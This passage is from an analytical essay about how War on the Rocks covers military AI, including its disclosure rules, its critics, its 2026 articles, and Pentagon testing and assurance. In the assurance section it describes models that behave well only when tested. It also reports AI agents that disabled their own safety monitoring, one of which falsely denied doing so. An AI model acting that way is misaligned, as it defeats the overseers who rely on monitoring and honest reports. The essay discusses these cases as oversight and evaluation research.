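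datarepublican's criticism is stronger on conflicts of interest. Neither the general submission rules nor the Cogs of War page requires authors to disclose a financial interest. The general rules ask for a short biography and suggest that government employees may want to add a disclaimer. The site's *Writer portal* makes authors confirm each requirement on a form, which could ask for more than the public rules do. Comparable publications have explicit disclosure rules. The Texas National Security Review requires authors, reviewers and editors to declare conflicts, and Small Wars Journal requires it of authors. The *Editorial policy* of Responsible Statecraft, a magazine that argues for a more restrained foreign policy, asks outside contributors to disclose conflicts before publication and prohibits sponsored content. Van Roo disclosed his stake, but no published rule required him to, and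 another executive might not disclose theirs.

The establishment datarepublican means is different from the one now running the Pentagon. War on the Rocks won't call the Defense Department the Department of War unless Congress changes the name by law. It has also published an article criticizing the department's AI strategy, which requires the department to adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of release and leaves how to do so to later guidance. The article warned against merely speeding up delivery of systems the department cannot yet use at scale.

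Opponents of militarism have almost the opposite complaint, that officials and technology companies agree too readily on building military AI. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who in the 1980s helped organize computer professionals against automating nuclear command, made this case against the NSCAI in an interview in *AI and National Security* (Hendrix, 2021). She noted that its members came from companies such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, from the defense and intelligence agencies, and from universities with Pentagon funding. She allowed that they might have been chosen for their expertise, but said they also stood to gain from more spending on AI. She objected most to the commission's assumptions that security depends on military dominance, that dominance depends on AI, and that the flaws in AI are a reason to invest more in it.

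Suchman and Emile Ayoub of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, were criticizing the circle around War on the Rocks and did not discuss the site itself. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) quoted Ayoub in July on AI companies' success in presenting regulation as a danger to national security. But Suchman named Schmidt, Work and Shanahan as figures who kept reappearing in that circle, and Schmidt and Work had used War on the Rocks to ask what might happen if the United States failed to develop AI. Her remark that AI is largely a marketing term has dated badly now that a language model has helped pick targets in a war, but her objection to the commission's assumptions does not depend on that remark.

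Suchman made an argument that closely fits Van Roo's article four years before it appeared. She said that automation speeds up war, and that its supporters then cite the speed as a reason for more automation. Van Roo argues that adversaries are shortening the time they need to decide, so the United States must field its own swarm of agents. Even Summers, who is much more worried about speed, wants to redesign oversight so that militaries can keep using these systems. Suchman instead wanted countries to negotiate agreements that would slow the fighting down.

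## How much attention it gives to catastrophic risk and alignment

Suchman criticized people who want more military AI. Another criticism is that War on the Rocks covers adopting AI, staying ahead of China and making systems work in battle at length, but seldom discusses whether an advanced AI could escape human control. This criticism seems to have no well-known author, and the closest published versions are about the whole field.

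The international relations scholar Seva Gunitsky wrote in *We're all going to die?* (2026) that almost nobody in his discipline was asking what a threat to the species would do to world politics. He distrusted the percentages that AI researchers and executives put on extinction, because there are no past cases to base them on, but he thought even a tiny chance deserved study. Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers had written in CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024) that catastrophic risks that matter to national security get lost between arguments about biased algorithms and arguments about extinction. Neither work is about War on the Rocks, so they make the charge plausible without showing that it is true of the site.

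The charge also conflates catastrophic risk with alignment, which is a narrower question. A nuclear war started by an AI's false warning would be a catastrophe even if the AI had no aims of its own, and the site has covered that danger since the "Dead Hand" article.

### What it published in the second half of 2026

Searches for the site's AI coverage from June to November 2026 found fifteen items, including podcast episodes. Judging by their titles and introductions, four are mainly about competition with other countries, four about nuclear weapons, three about adopting AI, two about reliability, one about law and ethics, and one about the dangers of the most advanced AI in general, but none is mainly about losing control of AI.

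The three adoption pieces assume that the military will use AI widely. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) opens with a Pentagon poster for staff that reads "I want YOU to use AI" and with the 1.5 million users of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's in-house AI service. *AI Agents and the Unseen Work of War* (Pessin and Panter, 2026) discusses the administration and logistics behind the front. The third is Richards and Arrington's article on headquarters staffs.

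On competition, Lin's *Forged in a Knife Fight* (2026) examines the fierce rivalry among China's AI companies, and Kreps's *The Integrated Circuit and the Future of AI Leadership* (2026) looks back at an earlier American technology. Elbaum's *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (2026) warns that adversaries can copy the logic of the public models underlying the Pentagon's systems without breaking into those systems. On reliability, Search's *A Rulebook for Surprises* (2026) draws on his flight tests of uncrewed combat aircraft. Summers wrote the only piece on law and ethics.

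The nuclear coverage is the strongest evidence against the broad version of the charge. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) return to their 2024 article on the risks and benefits of AI in the nuclear chain of command. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) examines how automating launch decisions could make nuclear threats more credible. Explaining why such a threat might work is different from recommending it, and Horowitz was one of the first critics of the "Dead Hand" proposal in 2019. He and Schwartz discussed the article in *Automating Nuclear Threats in the Age of AI* (Schwartz, Horowitz and Panda, 2026), an episode of the site's nuclear podcast. Two weeks later, Philip Reiner was the guest on *AI, Nuclear Command and Control, and Competitive Dynamics* (Reiner and Panda, 2026), an episode about AI advancing faster than a nuclear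 culture built on caution.

Seven of the fifteen items appeared in Cogs of War, the section Booz Allen sponsors. None of the seven is about nuclear weapons or the general dangers of advanced AI. That could simply be because the section covers technology and industry.

These counts are rough. The search may have missed articles, and it found none from November. Sorting articles by their main question also leaves out their secondary topics, so an article about AI agents could spend several paragraphs on deception and still be counted under adoption.

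Rebecca Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, comes closest to addressing catastrophic risk and alignment. She examines the habit of comparing AI to nuclear weapons, including a congressional commission's call for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI. She notes that only the president can order a nuclear launch, and that the head of an AI company can likewise decide to release a model that might eventually contribute to harming millions. She wants to give the government time to deal with such threats, and she also compares nuclear safety with AI safety.

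But the harms she lists while discussing company heads are things "ill-intentioned actors" might do with AI, such as making biological weapons or attacking infrastructure. The list also includes taking over the entire internet, with a link to a *Guardian* article about whether AI could wipe out humanity, though the AI safety community's version of that scenario doesn't require an ill-intentioned person.

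In *Proving the Negative*, Mark Daley (2026) discusses a policy that many people worried about loss of control also want. He imagines an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare in advance any AI training run above a set amount of computation and to allow it to be monitored. Laboratories and cloud providers would keep records that are hard to falsify, and a joint secretariat would check them against chip inventories. He mainly argues that fixing one verification problem can worsen another. More access gives each side more assurance that the other is complying but exposes more secrets. Limiting access to protect those secrets leaves doubts, which opponents at home can use to demand more access.

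Daley wants monitoring to prevent either government from being caught in a strategic surprise by the other. He admits that the bargain could fail if one side expected a lead in AI to bring a lasting monopoly, since the leader would then gain from secrecy. Even the leader might have a reason to take part if it feared losing control of a dangerous model that could harm its own country. Daley's opening case for an agreement omits this reason and relies only on rivalry.

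In September 2025 War on the Rocks published Andrew Hill and Dustin Blair's "Alien Oracles," about military decisions made with AI that nobody can explain. The problem is related to alignment, because a commander who can't tell why a system recommends a strike would also struggle to tell whether it was pursuing the right goal.

### Kane and Chaudhry on testing

The August 2026 article by Jordan Kane and Hamza Chaudhry shows that people from the AI safety community do write for the site. Chaudhry leads work on AI and national security at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. Kane is a fellow of the Horizon Institute for Public Service and a former fellow of the Center for the Governance of AI. Before that, she spent nine years with the watchdog for Afghan reconstruction. Kane and Chaudhry do not mention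 superintelligence, extinction or deceptive models in the article.

Its subject is the gap between how fast the Pentagon deploys AI and how well it can check those systems. The strategy that ordered the department to adopt new models within 30 days also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing rules that are not set by law. A presidential memorandum of June 5 then made assurance one of its four pillars, defining it as ensuring that AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and follows the law. But the memorandum did not make any office responsible for assurance or direct any money to it.

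Two Defense Department offices might have taken on this work. The Responsible AI Office began writing clearer test procedures in the spring, then lost staff to buyouts and an order to return to the office. In May 2025, Hegseth cut the staff of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation by about half, and that office has since dropped nearly 100 programs from its oversight list. The department therefore depends heavily on tests that vendors supply for their own products. In May 2026, it increased the number of approved suppliers of advanced models on its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluators.

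Kane and Chaudhry's most telling evidence is how little has been published about the accuracy of Maven, the targeting system used in the war with Iran. In 2024 an Army corps found that Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, against 84 percent for human analysts. No newer figure is public, although Central Command used the system to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. Maven may have improved a great deal since 2024, but Kane and Chaudhry's point is that outsiders can't tell.

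They also cite a weaker number, that advanced models get 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions wrong on a test called HalluLens. That test came out in 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones it scored, so the range is weak evidence about the models the Pentagon was receiving in August 2026.

They also worry that people will trust a model more than they should because it writes fluently and supplies exact coordinates. In 2003, Patriot missile batteries running largely on automatic shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq, killing three aircrew. A later inquiry found that operators had no way to question the system once its assumptions stopped holding. The article also cites a *+972 Magazine* report that Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds reviewing each person an AI system had flagged in Gaza. The Israeli military disputes parts of the report.

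Other specialists share this concern. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, from Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's global affairs center, ranks excessive trust in automation first among the dangers of human-machine teams.

Kane and Chaudhry present testing as a way to get more AI into use, because commanders bypass tools they don't trust. Scharre made a similar case in a CNAS commentary (2026), writing that bureaucracy, slow purchasing and military culture hold back adoption, and that assurance needs to catch up with the Pentagon's new speed. This is a shrewd way to address officers who want AI that works, but a reader could agree with every recommendation without considering whether a capable system might resist correction.

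Their recommendations are practical. They would give new models provisional security accreditation, so that the paperwork doesn't outlast the model, but would still test separately whether each model does what the vendor claims. Universities and federally funded research centers would run these tests on every new version and measure accuracy against human analysts. Congress has already authorized a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and an oversight committee. The department had set up none of them, although the deadlines had passed.

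### What assurance leaves out

Taken literally, the memorandum's definition of assurance covers much of alignment, because a steerable and controllable system does what its operators want. The tests that Kane and Chaudhry propose cover less. They would catch a model that misidentifies a truck, invents a fact, or obeys instructions an enemy has hidden in a document. Experiments with operators would also show whether people check the model's work at the speed of a real campaign.

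But all of these tests rely on a model behaving in use roughly as it does during testing. A model that could recognize tests, and had learned to behave well only during them, would pass. To catch it, evaluators would need scenarios in which the model would benefit from cheating and appears to be unobserved. They would then compare its report of its actions with records it cannot alter.

The problem already exists in a mild form. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company disclosed two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that this might be harmless over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation. These were not military systems, and nothing indicates that the agents had a larger plan. But a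 score for spotting vehicles in satellite images would not have revealed this behavior, and the control software that Van Roo recommended on the site would help only if the agents could not tamper with it.

A War on the Rocks article from November 2025 shows how assurance can move even further from this problem. It contrasts technical definitions of trustworthy AI with one set by operators, which measures trust by adoption in the field, and says the operators' definition is arguably the only one that matters. A system that was very good at seeming trustworthy would score highly by that measure.

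### What comparable outlets publish

Some publications with similar readers have gone further. In November 2026 the news site Defense One ran a long story by Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*, on experts who think superintelligent AI could arrive within a year as AI speeds up its own development. The comparison is a little unfair because War on the Rocks doesn't accept news reporting, but its rules allow commentary on the subject.

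The Modern War Institute has published an essay on superintelligence and nuclear deterrence, but its wider output looks much like that of War on the Rocks. The titles in the Winter 2026 issue of its *Modern War Journal* (2026) are mostly about command, training, Ukraine and the human role in targeting.

The boldest military example is Ben Zweibelson's *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by Marine Corps University Press. Zweibelson expects AI to exceed human ability within a decade or less and argues that this would immediately upend strategic thought. He calls for a new philosophy of war, "techno-eschatology." A publisher inside the armed forces was willing to print a much stranger argument about advanced AI than any in the fifteen War on the Rocks items.

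Think tanks have also taken up advanced AI. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* focuses on competition, analyzing how Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power through artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. RAND has gone beyond competition. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarizes a RAND strategy that aims to secure an American advantage and also "ensure humanity's survival with agency" through the arrival of superintelligence. It recommends spending on AI safety, better visibility into who has computing power, and emergency plans. Clark co-founded Anthropic and is hardly a neutral reader, but the strategy's stated aim is clear.

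### Whether the emphasis is reasonable

Jake Steckler's *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026) gives the best argument for writing about military AI the way War on the Rocks does, although it is not about the site. Steckler doubts that rogue AI will use military force to overthrow governments. He argues that poorly controlled AI in military settings is already a serious threat, and that many of the fixes for it would also reduce the more extreme risks. He adds that national security professionals are likely to dismiss takeover scenarios but may listen to arguments about present dangers. Steckler has also studied the practical side of the subject, and his Carnegie Endowment paper, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), lists testing among eight bottlenecks that slow the Pentagon's use of AI.

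Steckler is probably right about the audience. In September 2026 the Pentagon's chief technology officer dismissed a widely shared warning from an Anthropic researcher (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). But the dismissal is also a reason to publish such warnings in War on the Rocks, where officials might take an argument from a fellow officer more seriously than one from an AI company.

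His claim that the fixes overlap is less secure. Independent evaluators, reliable logs and operators with time to think would help against both a faulty model and a deceptive one, but accuracy tests alone would not. Takeover scenarios are also linked to the site's usual articles about adoption, which discuss how much militaries should depend on AI. Steckler quotes the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra, who fears that governments and militaries may come to depend fully on AI systems, which would allow rogue ones to seize power. Richards and Arrington's warning about understaffed headquarters concerns the same dependence, but the danger they describe is an ordinary breakdown.

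In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (*Texas National Security Review*, winter 2023–24), the political scientist Jon Lindsay argued that AI was unlikely to transform war because automation depends on stable institutions, which are easier to find in commerce than in war. Maven's part in the campaign against Iran seems to count against this view but does not refute it, since Maven's accuracy there is unknown. Even if Lindsay is right about how useful AI would be in war, an AI that is a poor strategist could still switch off its monitoring.

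A simpler defense is that other publications cover alignment. Readers can follow it in AI Frontiers, which the Center for AI Safety backs, so a magazine about war need not repeat it. This defense holds for people who read both, but an officer who reads only defense publications would miss the subject, and officers will help decide how much authority to give AI systems.

Some critics think existential risk already gets too much attention in defense debates. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, describe how engineers judge nuclear plants and other dangerous systems. Society decides how much risk it will accept, and the builders must then show that the system stays below that limit. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and AI safety organizations have replaced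 this practice with vaguer terms and tests of their own. In their view, talk of an arms race and of speculative existential dangers then helps to justify using AI in the military under lower safety standards.

This is a serious objection to some AI safety advocacy, especially the argument that a responsible country must build dangerous AI before a rival does. But it is hard to prove that such talk caused the lower standards. The administration's wish for speed is a simpler explanation for the cuts to the Pentagon's testing office and the 30-day rule, and fear of rogue AI was evidently not why the department's technology chief wanted speed. The accusation also does not fit Kane and Chaudhry well. One of them works for an organization known for warning about extinction, yet in War on the Rocks they asked, much as Khlaaf and West do, for independent proof that a system works before anyone relies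 on it to choose a target.
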